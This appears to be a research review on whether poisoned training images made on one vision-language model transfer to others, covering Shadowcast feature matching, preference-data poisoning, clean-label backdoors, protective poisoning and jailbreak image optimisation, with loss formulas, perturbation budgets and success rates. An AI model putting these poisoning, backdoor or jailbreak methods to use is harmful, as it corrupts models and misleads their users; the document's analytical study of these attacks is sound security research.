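# Transfer of poisoned training images between vision-language models

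## How a poisoned image acts on a vision-language model, and what counts as transfer

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants examples that teach the model something its builder did not intend. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLM builders often get their training images from the internet or from crowdworkers, which gives attackers a chance to plant their own. An attacker who alters a few images, too slightly for anyone to notice, can make a VLM trained on them misdescribe a subject, such as a politician or a dashboard warning light.

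The attacker has to compute the alteration on some model, called the surrogate. The model under attack, called the victim, may have quite different components. The attack transfers if the same altered images also work on the victim. In experiments, poisoning attacks have transferred partially. Findings conflict for adversarial images, which mislead a trained model without affecting its training. Some large studies have found almost no transfer between VLMs, while other experiments have, in a sizeable share of cases, changed the answers of models that weren't used to make the images.

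### The parts of a vision-language model

Most open VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into feature vectors, typically one for each small square patch. The connector converts those vectors into inputs for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, put this as a composition of functions, which with F for the encoder, C for the connector and L for the language model comes to:

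answer = L( C( F(image) ), prompt )

The language model L receives information about the picture only through F and C. If the encoder's output is misleading, L cannot use the original pixels to correct it.

LLaVA, an open VLM from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, is one of the simplest examples of this design. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the first LLaVA paper, the connector is a single matrix that multiplies CLIP's features to produce vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these vectors as if they were extra words. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the next version, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer perceptron (two linear layers with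 a nonlinear step between them) and switched to a CLIP encoder that takes larger images, 336 pixels square.

Other connectors are more complex. The Q-Former, from Salesforce's BLIP-2, is a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors. These vectors collect information from the encoder's output, and a linear layer passes the result to the language model.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the connector learns from pairs of images and captions to line up image features with the language model's word embeddings. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, the model trains on questions and requests about images, paired with the desired responses. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 pairs for the first stage and 665,000 examples for the second, and the whole run took about a day on one machine with eight A100 processors. Many groups can afford that, and few of them will probably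 have made all their own data.

The second stage updates different components in different models. LLaVA trains the connector and the language model, while InstructBLIP, which is built on BLIP-2, trains only the Q-Former (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023, *InstructBLIP*). Both follow the usual practice of freezing the vision encoder, so its weights do not change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to instruction tuning rather than to the architecture. The poison therefore enters at the stage where the model learns how to talk about images.

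### Matching features

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, introduced the attack that most of the later discussion starts from. It has an original concept, the subject that the model is to misdescribe, and a destination concept, what the model is to say instead. In one of their tasks the original concept is Donald Trump and the destination concept is Joe Biden. The attacker takes a photograph d of Biden and a photograph o of Trump, and searches for a poisoned image p that solves:

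minimise ‖F(p) − F(o)‖₂ subject to ‖p − d‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker chooses the poisoned image p to minimise the ordinary distance between its feature vector and that of the Trump photograph. No pixel value in p may differ from the corresponding value in the Biden photograph by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, so a colour value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. As a result, p still looks like Biden to a person, but the encoder's output for it is close to its output for Trump.

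The attacker searches using projected gradient descent. Each step computes the direction in which to change each pixel to reduce the distance, changes it slightly, and trims any total change that exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps, which took an average of 86 seconds per image with LLaVA-1.5's encoder on one graphics card. The objective does not include the connector, the language model or any text.

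The text comes separately. An off-the-shelf VLM describes the clean Biden photograph, and a language model rewrites the description so that it names Biden. The caption is true of the picture, so a reviewer who checks the pair finds nothing wrong with it. (The destination can also be a whole narrative: in another task, pictures of healthy meals with captions that praise their nutrients teach the model to recommend junk food.)

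A truthful example can teach a falsehood because the connector receives F(p), not p, during tuning. F(p) lies in the region of feature space where the encoder puts pictures of Trump, but the target text says "Joe Biden", so the parts under training are in effect given a picture of Trump with the wrong caption. Training adjusts the connector, the language model or both so that vectors in that region lead to text about Biden. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump, the frozen encoder puts it in the same region, and the rest of the model answers with Biden's name.

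The attack depends on the encoder placing other photographs of Trump near the one the attacker picked. Otherwise, what the model learns from the poisoned image would not carry over to new pictures. Xu and colleagues tested on 200 images that were not used to craft the poisoned images. The encoder must also stay frozen during training. If it is trained with the rest of the model, the poisoned image and the real photographs of Trump are not guaranteed to stay close together.

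For the attack to transfer to a victim whose encoder is a different network G, G(p) must lie near G(o), but the attacker has arranged this only for F. In pixels, p is still almost exactly the Biden photograph. If the alteration has little effect on G's output, then G(p) lies near G(d), and the victim trains on what amounts to a well-captioned picture of Joe Biden. Partial transfer presumably occurs when the alteration moves G's output part of the way towards G(o).

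### Which models share an encoder

Transfer therefore depends on how F and G are related. In the simplest case, they are the same network. The table lists the encoder and connector of each model that recurs in this literature. Like CLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP 2 are encoders trained on images with their captions. InternViT is the encoder of the InternVL series. "2B" means two billion parameters.

| Model | Vision encoder | Connector |
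|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | two-layer perceptron |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | Q-Former that also takes in the instruction, then a linear layer |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | BLIP-2's Q-Former, then a linear layer |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, 448 pixels | linear layer over merged patches |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | SigLIP 2 Large | two-layer perceptron |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | SigLIP 2 So400m | two-layer perceptron |
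| InternVL3.5 1B | InternViT-300M | two-layer perceptron |
| InternVL3.5 8B | InternViT-300M | two-layer perceptron |

The entries for MiniGPT-v2, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are the configurations commonly given for those models and are less certain than those in the first three rows.

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share an encoder. According to *MiniGPT-4* (2023), the model uses BLIP-2's visual encoder and pre-trained Q-Former. InstructBLIP also starts from BLIP-2, and Dai and colleagues describe MiniGPT-4's components in the same way. Neither model changes the encoder in training, so the weights are identical and F is the same function in both. F is the only part of the model that the feature-matching objective uses, so an image crafted on one of these models is also a poison for the other, as far as the encoder goes.

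InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have different connectors. InstructBLIP retrains the Q-Former and feeds the user's instruction into it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports that pretraining MiniGPT-4 updates only the linear layer.

LLaVA-1.5 shares its encoder with no other model in the table. MiniGPT-v2 uses an EVA-CLIP encoder, as InstructBLIP does, if its table entry is right. This matters for Shadowcast, in which Xu and colleagues crafted images on InstructBLIP and on MiniGPT-v2 to attack LLaVA-1.5. They describe these VLMs as differing in encoder, connector and language-model weights. Both surrogates do differ from LLaVA-1.5 in these ways, but it is much less clear that they differ from each other. The two tests may therefore both measure transfer from EVA-CLIP to CLIP.

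Newer models from the same family do not necessarily share an encoder. The two sizes of Qwen3-VL use encoders from one series but of different sizes, so they are different networks. The two sizes of InternVL3.5 start from the same encoder. But if a maker trains the encoder along with the rest of the model, copies that began identical end up with different weights, so F and G are related but no longer the same function.

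### What the attacker holds, and when the image acts

Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access to the victim model. A white-box attacker has all of its weights. A grey-box attacker has only the vision encoder, which is all that the feature-matching objective needs. Many VLMs use encoders that anybody can download, so this access is often easy to get. A black-box attacker has no part of the victim and crafts the images on another open model. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter black-box setting, in which the attacker also cannot query the victim.

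Terms such as "black-box" describe the attacker's access to the victim model, not how much the two models differ. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim may choose CLIP because it is popular, and the victim may be LLaVA, which uses the same or nearly the same image encoder. The experiment still counts as black-box. Zhang and colleagues complain that most studies of encoder-based attacks rely on such a match. A black-box success rate therefore means little unless we know which encoder each model used.

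Poisoned images also differ from adversarial images in when they take effect. An adversarial image misleads a trained model when someone submits that image, and the next user, who submits an unaltered picture, gets a normal answer. A poisoned image changes the model during training. The model then gives wrong answers to people who upload ordinary pictures and ask ordinary questions, with no further action by the attacker.

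The two kinds of image can be very similar as files. Zhang and colleagues also perturb images through an encoder alone, using projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255, though they apply that budget as an average and make larger changes in the regions that matter to the caption. But their goal is to push the features away from those of the clean image, without aiming for any particular target.

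Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for an adversarial image to transfer. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must carry through the victim's connector and language model to the answer. The first condition applies to poisoned images in much the same way. The second differs because the victim's connector and language model train on the poisoned image rather than only processing it.

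The papers also score attacks differently, even where they use the same term, attack success rate (ASR). In the Trump-to-Biden task, Xu and colleagues count a success only when the answer mentions Biden and does not mention Trump. For classification and question answering, Zhang and colleagues count any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The second standard is much easier to meet, so a low score under it indicates a weaker attack than the same score under the first.

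### Three uses of "cross-model"

Papers on poisoning often report that a method works "across models", which can refer to at least three different experiments. In transfer proper, the researcher crafts a set of images once and adds those same images to another model's training data. Shadowcast ran a black-box test of this kind and found that the attack generally survives but loses some strength. In the second kind of experiment, the researcher reruns the method against each model and crafts new images every time, which shows that the method works on several models but not that any particular image does. In the third, an attacker tampers with the weights of an encoder that several VLMs then adopt, so the attack can spread through the encoder without any images being transferred.

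*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of crafting anew, and it uses poisoning as a defence. It aims to stop a malicious user from collecting somebody's photographs from social media and fine-tuning a VLM to recognise that person and reveal private facts about them. The owner alters the photographs before posting them, which pushes each photograph's features after the connector towards the exact opposite direction. Fine-tuning then links the person's name to a region of feature space where unaltered photographs of that person do not lie.

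The success rate here is the malicious user's, so the poisoner wants it to be low. With simple prompts, the tuned LLaVA-1.5 model identified the person in 94.00% of test cases when none of the photographs were altered and in 2.14% when all were. With four-fifths altered, it still identified the person in 50.69% of cases, so the protection requires altering nearly all the photographs.

Under the heading "Cross-Model Generalizability", Miao and colleagues report rates of 3.12% for Qwen-VL and 5.24% for MiniGPT-v2. The comparison omits the rates for unaltered photographs on those two models, so the size of the drop is unknown. They applied the method to each model independently, and they say that the effect can hold across families "when the protected data are generated separately for each target model". The images for Qwen-VL were thus fitted to Qwen-VL's own encoder and connector. The result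 repeats a white-box or near-white-box success on further models, and it does not show whether images made for one model work on another. This gap is serious for their purpose, because people who post holiday pictures cannot know which model a stalker will fine-tune and need one set of images that works on all of them.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, also report results on several VLMs (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP). CBV is a backdoor attack, meaning that the trained model misbehaves only on images that carry a trigger. The trigger is a single faint perturbation, computed on CLIP, that the attacker can add to any picture. A diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) makes each poisoned image by redrawing the most prominent region of a clean one, while CLIP steers the result towards the features of an image with the trigger. Guo and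 colleagues stress that the caption stays unchanged, and they don't class Shadowcast as a clean-label attack because it rewrites its captions. Xu and colleagues had used the term for any pair in which the caption fits the picture.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the four models described people as dogs in 84% to 88% of captions for images with the trigger. Guo and colleagues count this as a test of transfer because no VLM was used to make the images, and their argument seems right. They do not say explicitly that all four models were trained on the same set of files, but the method uses nothing from the victim model, so a second set would differ from the first only through the generator's randomness. CBV therefore belongs with Shadowcast rather than DP²-VL. The test on LLaVA-1.5 is much easier than the other three, though, because the surrogate and the victim's encoder are both CLIP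 models.

Surprisingly, similarity to CLIP seems to matter little. In captioning, the figure was 85.77% for LLaVA-1.5 and 87.71% for InstructBLIP, whose encoder is EVA-CLIP. If similarity to CLIP mattered much, LLaVA-1.5 would probably have had a clearly higher figure. Part of the reason may be that a backdoor attacker can also add the same strong pattern to every test image. Someone who poisons a concept can't do this, because the test photograph is a stranger's and is unaltered. CBV's figures are evidence that a backdoor can transfer, but they can be extended to concept poisoning only with great caution.

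## The case that poisoned images transfer

Only two papers seem to have poisoned a concept with images made on one VLM and then trained a different VLM on the same images. *Shadowcast* (Xu et al., NeurIPS 2024) used VLMs from 2023, while *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) used VLMs from 2025 and attacked a later stage of training. In both experiments, the images kept part of their effect on the new model. The newer experiment shows more clearly how large that part is and gives much stronger evidence that the altered pixels caused it.

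### Shadowcast on the encoder it was made for

Xu and colleagues used four tasks. Two are label attacks, in which the poisoned model misidentifies what an image shows: the Trump-to-Biden task and one that passes off a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The other two are persuasion attacks, in which the model generates a misleading argument: the junk-food task and one claiming that playing video games is good for a child's physical health. For each concept, they collected more than 500 photographs through Google's image search and sorted them by hand, which left about 200 for making poisoned images, separate from the test set.

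The victim model, LLaVA-1.5, was fine-tuned on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs, a poison rate of 0.14% to 5.7%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128, which took fewer than 30 updates. With 50 poisoned pairs, each batch contained about two of them on average.

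When the images were crafted on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, 30 poisoned pairs raised the ASR above 60% on the label tasks. More than 50 pairs raised it above 95% for Trump-to-Biden and above 80% for the warning lights. Scores on VizWiz and GQA, two benchmarks of questions about images, barely changed, so a builder who relied on such tests would not notice the poisoning. When Xu and colleagues crafted images on MiniGPT-v2 and trained the same model on them, about 50 poisoned pairs raised the ASR above 50%.

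Persuasion answers are harder to score, because a model can call food healthy in many ways. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether each answer agreed with the destination concept. Its judgments matched those of human raters 99% of the time.

In the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 trained only on the clean data already described video games as good for physical health in about 50% of the test images. An ASR of 60% would therefore mean a rise of only ten points, while 60% on Trump-to-Biden is presumably almost all due to the attack. Xu and colleagues take the video-game result as evidence that poisoning can also shift a model that starts out neutral. That seems fair when the shift is large, but in a transfer test the effect is smaller, and the high starting point makes the ASR hard to interpret.

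### From InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA-1.5

Xu and colleagues' main transfer test runs from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA-1.5. They plot the attack success rates as curves and do not give the numbers in the text. They report that the attack weakens but generally remains potent, and that its success rate rose consistently with the number of poisoned pairs on every task and from both surrogates, except on JunkFood-to-HealthyFood with images from MiniGPT-v2.

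So seven of the eight combinations of task and surrogate showed the consistent increase an attacker would hope for. But a consistent increase can end at a low level or a high one. A rise from 5% to 25% and a rise from 20% to 90% both qualify, and they would pose very different risks to anyone who trains on images from the internet.

The paper opens with a poisoned LLaVA-1.5 calling a hamburger and fries healthy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to images crafted on MiniGPT-v2. If so, the attack worked in the one combination that went against the trend. But in their appendix, a model poisoned with images crafted on LLaVA-1.5 itself gives nearly the same answer, so the example is weak evidence of transfer.

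An appendix also tests the opposite direction, from LLaVA-1.5 to MiniGPT-v2, and again finds the attack weaker overall but generally potent. Poisoned images therefore transfer between these two models whichever one is the surrogate. There seems to be no published test of transfer from LLaVA to InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4. Testing images made with InstructBLIP on MiniGPT-4 would be especially useful, because the two models share an encoder and any loss of strength would have to come from the other components. Xu and colleagues took their 3,500 clean examples from MiniGPT-4's tuning data, but they did not attack the model.

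When crafting poisoned images on InstructBLIP, Xu and colleagues randomly resized and cropped them at each step, because InstructBLIP's training does the same to its images. They did not do this when crafting on MiniGPT-v2. The exception on the junk-food task may reflect this difference rather than any property of MiniGPT-v2, or it may be chance.

The test is also not quite black-box, because LLaVA-1.5, the victim model, wrote the first drafts of the captions. A true black-box attacker would have to use another model. This probably matters little, since the later rewriting removes much of the original wording and many models can describe a photograph.

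Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to "adversarial transferability in vision models", an older finding that an image altered to fool one image classifier often fools another. They did not check whether this applies to the encoders used here. They could have done so with little compute by running the poisoned images through LLaVA-1.5's encoder and measuring whether their features moved towards the original concept. If the features had not moved, the success on LLaVA-1.5 would have needed another explanation.

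Later work has tended to repeat the claim in a stronger form. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists Shadowcast as effective across different architectures and prompts, but gives no rates and does not mention the drop.

### What the captions might do without the images

The captions in the poisoned pairs are an obvious candidate for that other explanation, because they train the model too. With 200 poisoned pairs in the Trump-to-Biden task, more than one in twenty training texts names Joe Biden. Training on them might make a model more likely to output "Joe Biden" for any older man in a suit at a podium, even if nobody had altered the images. Likewise, 200 captions praising the vitamins in a meal might make a model more likely to describe any meal as healthy.

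This effect would grow with the number of poisoned pairs, just as the measured attack success rate did. It would also look like transfer, because the captions are the same whichever model the attacker uses to craft the images.

The remedy is an unperturbed control, a second copy of the victim trained on the same captions with the original images. Only the difference between the two copies counts as the effect of the perturbation. Xu and colleagues compare their poisoned models with a model trained on the clean data alone, but they describe no run that paired the same captions with unaltered images.

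The omission hardly matters for the grey-box results on the label tasks, because a few dozen accurate captions of Joe Biden are very unlikely to make a model misname Donald Trump more than 95% of the time. The transfer results are weaker, so the captions could account for a larger share of them. This is most concerning on the video-game task, where even a slight effect from the captions would be enough to make the clean model answer yes more often.

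The junk-food exception suggests that the perturbations made some difference. ASR rose less steadily with MiniGPT-v2's images than with InstructBLIP's, though the same captions presumably accompanied both. If captions alone had driven the rise, it should have been equally steady. This inference rests on one irregular curve, so it can't replace a control.

### Poisoning preference data

Jian and Yang attack Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training stage that uses prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. Training widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse answer, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. VLM builders use DPO to reduce hallucination, among other things.

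A poisoned example has a photograph of Joe Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a better answer that names Biden and a worse one that names Donald Trump. The question, answers and ranking are correct. The attacker changes only the photograph, within the same limit of 8/255 that Shadowcast uses. The attacker wants the trained model to identify Trump as Biden in ordinary photographs while still recognising Biden.

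The identity task uses Shadowcast's photographs. Jian and Yang add two tasks about simple attributes, in which the attack tries to make the model call red cars blue and red traffic lights green. The traffic light task might be the most worrying if anybody used such a model near a road.

Where Shadowcast matches features, Jian and Yang start from the effect that training should have and work backwards to the pixels. They define a margin T, which for the identity task is:

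T = average over clean photographs of Trump of [score("Trump" answer) − score("Biden" answer)]

An answer's score is its log-probability under the model, divided by its length. T starts out positive in a model that recognises Trump, and the attacker wants training to make T negative.

To find the best images exactly, the attacker would have to rerun the victim's training after each change to the pixels, which is far too expensive. Jian and Yang therefore consider a single training step. If the model starts at weights θ₀ and takes a step with learning rate η, then to a first approximation:

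T(after) ≈ T(before) − η ⟨g_t, g_c + g_p⟩

Here g_t is the gradient of T, meaning the direction in the space of weights in which T rises fastest. The gradients of the DPO loss on the clean and the poisoned examples are g_c and g_p, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Of these quantities, only g_p depends on the altered pixels. The attacker therefore solves:

maximise cos(g_t, g_p) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

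where δ is the change to the image. When g_p and g_t point the same way, a step that lowers the training loss on the poisoned pairs also lowers T. The victim's builder sees the model learn correct preferences, and the same updates teach it to misidentify Trump. Jian and Yang also add a small penalty on the total size of the change, to make it harder to see.

To compute g_p for this objective, the attacker passes the image through the encoder, connector and language model to get the loss, then backpropagates to the weights. The attacker then differentiates again to find how each pixel affects that gradient. This requires full access to the surrogate, whereas Shadowcast needs only the surrogate's encoder. The finished image also depends on many more details of the surrogate than a Shadowcast image does, which is some reason to expect it to transfer poorly.

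After 200 steps of this search, Jian and Yang rank the candidate pairs by how much a training step on each would reduce T, and keep the best. They start with 232 to 277 photographs per task and combine each with several pairs of answers to get more than 1,000 candidates. The clean training set has 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs, and 5% means about 614.

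### Success on the surrogate

The surrogate for the transfer test is Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B. The table below shows how often this model gave the attacker's answer on 200 held-out images per task, after training on data that Jian and Yang prepared in different ways. Wherever they added poison, the poisoning rate was 2% for the identity and traffic-light tasks and 5% for the car task.

| Training data for Qwen3-VL-2B | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
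|---|---|---|---|
| Clean preference data | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise on the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature matching, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient alignment, pairs picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient alignment, best pairs | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered images with swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The language model GPT-6-luna judged the answers, and its figures for the gradient-alignment attack are within 2.5 points of Jian and Yang's hand count.

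Random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, so the model is responding to the particular pattern in the pixels. For the comparison in the last row, Jian and Yang showed the model clean photographs of the original concept and openly marked the false answer as the better one. Invisible changes to correctly labelled images worked about as well as this mislabelling.

Feature matching did badly, even on its own encoder. Jian and Yang suggest that this is because answers in preference data carry finer distinctions than class labels do. That explanation is hard to accept for the identity task, because Xu and colleagues got rates above 95% with the same photographs and question. But the two experiments also differ in the model and the stage of training, and perhaps in how long the search ran. Xu and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps, while Jian and Yang used 200 for their own method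 and give no separate figure for this baseline. The low rates may mean that feature matching is weak in preference training, or that Jian and Yang did not optimize the baseline as fully as they could have.

### Transfer with an unperturbed control

To test transfer, Jian and Yang trained three other models, the larger Qwen3-VL-8B and two from the InternVL3.5 series, on the images they had crafted on Qwen3-VL-2B. They trained each model twice on the same selected preference pairs, once with the altered images and once with the originals.

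| Victim | Task | ASR, original images | ASR, altered images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Trump as Biden | 0.0% | 16.0% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Red car as blue | 0.5% | 15.0% | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Red light as green | 0.0% | 42.0% | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Trump as Biden | 0.5% | 12.5% | 12.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Red car as blue | 0.0% | 18.5% | 18.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Red light as green | 0.0% | 41.0% | 41.0 |
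| InternVL3.5-1B | Trump as Biden | 0.5% | 20.5% | 20.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Red car as blue | 0.0% | 15.5% | 15.5 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Red light as green | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.5 |

Shadowcast has no equivalent of the column for the original images. In that condition, the victim model trains on as many answers that name Biden, or call a car blue, as the poisoned victim does. It made the mistake on at most one test image in 200, so the text alone rarely, if ever, causes the mistake. The questions, answers and rankings are identical in the two runs, so the altered pixels must account for nearly all of the difference.

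The control also separates the effect of the poison from the ordinary effects of preference training, which can be large. InternVL3.5-8B gave the right answer for only 20.0% of green traffic lights before DPO, 64.5% after DPO with the original images, and 67.5% after DPO with the altered images. A comparison with only the model before DPO would not have shown how much of the change came from the poison. Compared with the original images, the altered images made little difference to the answers about green lights, but they made the model call 41.0% of red lights green.

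Chance cannot explain the gains. Even the smallest, for InternVL3.5-8B on the identity task, is a rise from one misnamed photograph to 25. The differences between victims are less certain. With 200 test images, a rate of about 15% has a margin of error of roughly five points. Each rate in the transfer test also corresponds to a whole number of images out of 200, so it probably comes from a single training run, whereas the surrogate's rates are averages over three. The ranking of the three victims on the identity and car tasks therefore means little, although InternVL3.5-1B seems more vulnerable than the others on traffic lights.

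Qwen3-VL-8B's gains are no larger overall than those of the InternVL models, even though it comes from the same family as the surrogate.

### How much of the effect survives

The attack was considerably less successful on the victim models than on the surrogate. On the identity task, the victims' attack success rates were 16% to 26% of the surrogate's 79.8%. On the car task, they were 23% to 28% of the surrogate's 66.5%. Transfer was best on the traffic light task, where the victims' rates were 42% to 60% of the surrogate's 98.0%.

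These ratios assume that the transfer test used the surrogate's poison rates of 2%, 5% and 2%, but Jian and Yang do not state the rates for that test. If they used more poison, the images lost more of their strength than the ratios suggest. The gains over the control are unaffected, because both versions of each victim trained on the same pairs.

Qwen3-VL-8B's low ASR on the car task comes mostly from using images crafted on another model, not from the model being hard to poison. When Jian and Yang crafted images on Qwen3-VL-8B itself, they found it more vulnerable than Qwen3-VL-2B on this task, with a poison rate of 5% in both cases. Its ASR must therefore have been above 66.5%, compared with 15.0% for the transferred images.

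Some of that loss may come from the text rather than the images. Preference training for VLMs tends to work better on answers the model wrote itself, so Jian and Yang had Qwen3-VL-2B write the answers for its own poisoned pairs. The transfer test appears to reuse those pairs, so each victim would have trained on answers another model wrote. Jian and Yang could have tested this by keeping the images fixed and letting each victim write its own answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can't have it write the answers, so the lower figures are more realistic, but they probably understate how well the images transfer.

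The InternVL models are also harder to assess on the identity task because they often refuse to identify people, which may hide much of the attack's effect. Before training, InternVL3.5-8B named Biden in none of his 200 photographs. After training on the poisoned data, it named him in 12.0% of them and misidentified Trump as Biden in 12.5% of the Trump photographs. In the control, which used unaltered images, the model named Biden correctly in 15.0% of his photographs but gave his name to Trump in only 0.5%, so the mistakes do not come from a general tendency to answer "Biden".

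The car and traffic-light tasks avoid the problem of refusals, and are also simpler than anything in Shadowcast. Jian and Yang did run Shadowcast's junk-food task. With images apparently crafted for each model and a poison rate of 2%, the ASR was 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. At 5%, it rose to 98.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 73.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. But they report neither a transfer test nor an unperturbed control for this task. Captions are most likely to cause some of the effect by themselves in persuasion tasks, so the gap Shadowcast left on this point is still open.

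The two papers do not share any victim models either. Xu and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and Jian and Yang poisoned Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. One of Jian and Yang's defence tests is relevant to the older kind of model. They mixed clean and poisoned training images from the car and traffic-light tasks and used CLIP encoders to look for outliers. When the best detector flagged a tenth of the images, it found between 8% and 13% of the poisoned ones, about as many as random picking would find. So the poisoned images do not stand out in CLIP's embeddings. The perturbation may barely affect CLIP, in which case a VLM built on it would be safe, or CLIP may place the altered blue cars among ordinary red ones. Finding out which is true would require training such a VLM on the images.

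### Whether more poison could make up the loss

Jian and Yang's theory suggests one way in which an attacker might compensate for weak transfer. They give every training pair a score ψ, which measures how strongly a training step on that pair would reduce the margin T. Let ψ_p be the average score of the poisoned pairs, ψ_c that of the clean pairs and ρ the poison rate. Their analysis guarantees that T becomes negative, so that the model on average prefers the false answer, if:

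ρ > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ)

The threshold κ depends on the model, the learning rate and the number of training steps. The formula applies when ψ_c is below κ and ψ_p is above it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ψ_c is 0 and κ is 1. If the poisoned pairs average 51 on the surrogate, the attacker needs a poison rate just over 2%. If the same pairs average 11 on the victim, because the images fit it less well, the attacker needs just over 10%. If their average on the victim falls to 1 or below, no amount of poison meets the condition.

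If transfer is only partial, an attacker could then still poison the victim by planting enough images, provided that each image's effect is not too weak. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes plain gradient descent, while Jian and Yang trained their models with a more elaborate optimiser. One could easily test the rough prediction by training the same victim on increasing amounts of transferred poison and checking whether the ASR approaches the surrogate's. Shadowcast's rising curves suggest that it would, but they lack a control. Jian and Yang include the control but report only one ASR for each victim and task.

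## The case that adversarial images do not transfer between vision-language models

The main evidence against transfer comes from adversarial images, which researchers show to models that are already trained, rather than from poisoned training data. Researchers optimise these images to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to give help it would normally refuse, such as writing instructions for a crime. A poisoner instead wants the model to misdescribe a subject.

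Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), published at ICLR 2025. They used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. An image optimised to jailbreak one VLM always worked on that model but almost never on another.

### How the images work

Each image had to work with many different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of a harmful request q and an answer r that complies with it, and searched for the image that minimises:

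loss(image) = − Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, image)

Here pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, image) is the probability that surrogate m gives answer n when it receives request n and the image. The loss sums over all pairs and surrogates, so it falls as the surrogates become more likely to comply with the requests. The search changes only the pixels. Computing the gradient requires the whole surrogate, including its connector and language model, as in Jian and Yang's poisoning attack.

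The images were 512 pixels square and started as random noise or an ordinary photograph. The search ran for 50,000 steps with no limit on how much a pixel could change, so it could alter an image far more than a poisoner who must keep each change within 8/255.

Schaeffer and colleagues used three sets of pairs. The first, a standard set called AdvBench, has 520 pairs, and all its answers begin with "Sure". The second has another 520, taken from conversations in which people deliberately provoked a model. Other language models wrote the third set, which has about 60,000 pairs on 51 harmful topics.

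Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus graded the victim models' answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled the grades to a 0 to 1 scale. Their percentages are therefore average grades, so 50% means an average grade of 3, not that half the answers were harmful.

### One surrogate or eight

The basic experiment used each of 30 VLMs in turn as the surrogate and tested the finished image on the others. Every image jailbroke its surrogate in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, but none jailbroke any of the other models.

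Sharing an encoder or a language model did not help the images transfer. The 30 models include pairs that share both, such as two that combine CLIP with Llama 2 7B. Transfer was much weaker than the poisoning studies reported. Jian and Yang's poisoned images kept between about a sixth and three-fifths of their success rate on models with other encoders.

People who attack image classifiers often improve transfer by optimising one image against several models at once, because an image that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. In each group, a single image jailbroke all eight members and no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached an equally low loss.

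### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier conditions, and found some transfer between nearly identical VLMs. The four models they tested had started with the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random connector weights. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image made on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. On the original grading scale, the other three went from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, while the first model reached 4.5.

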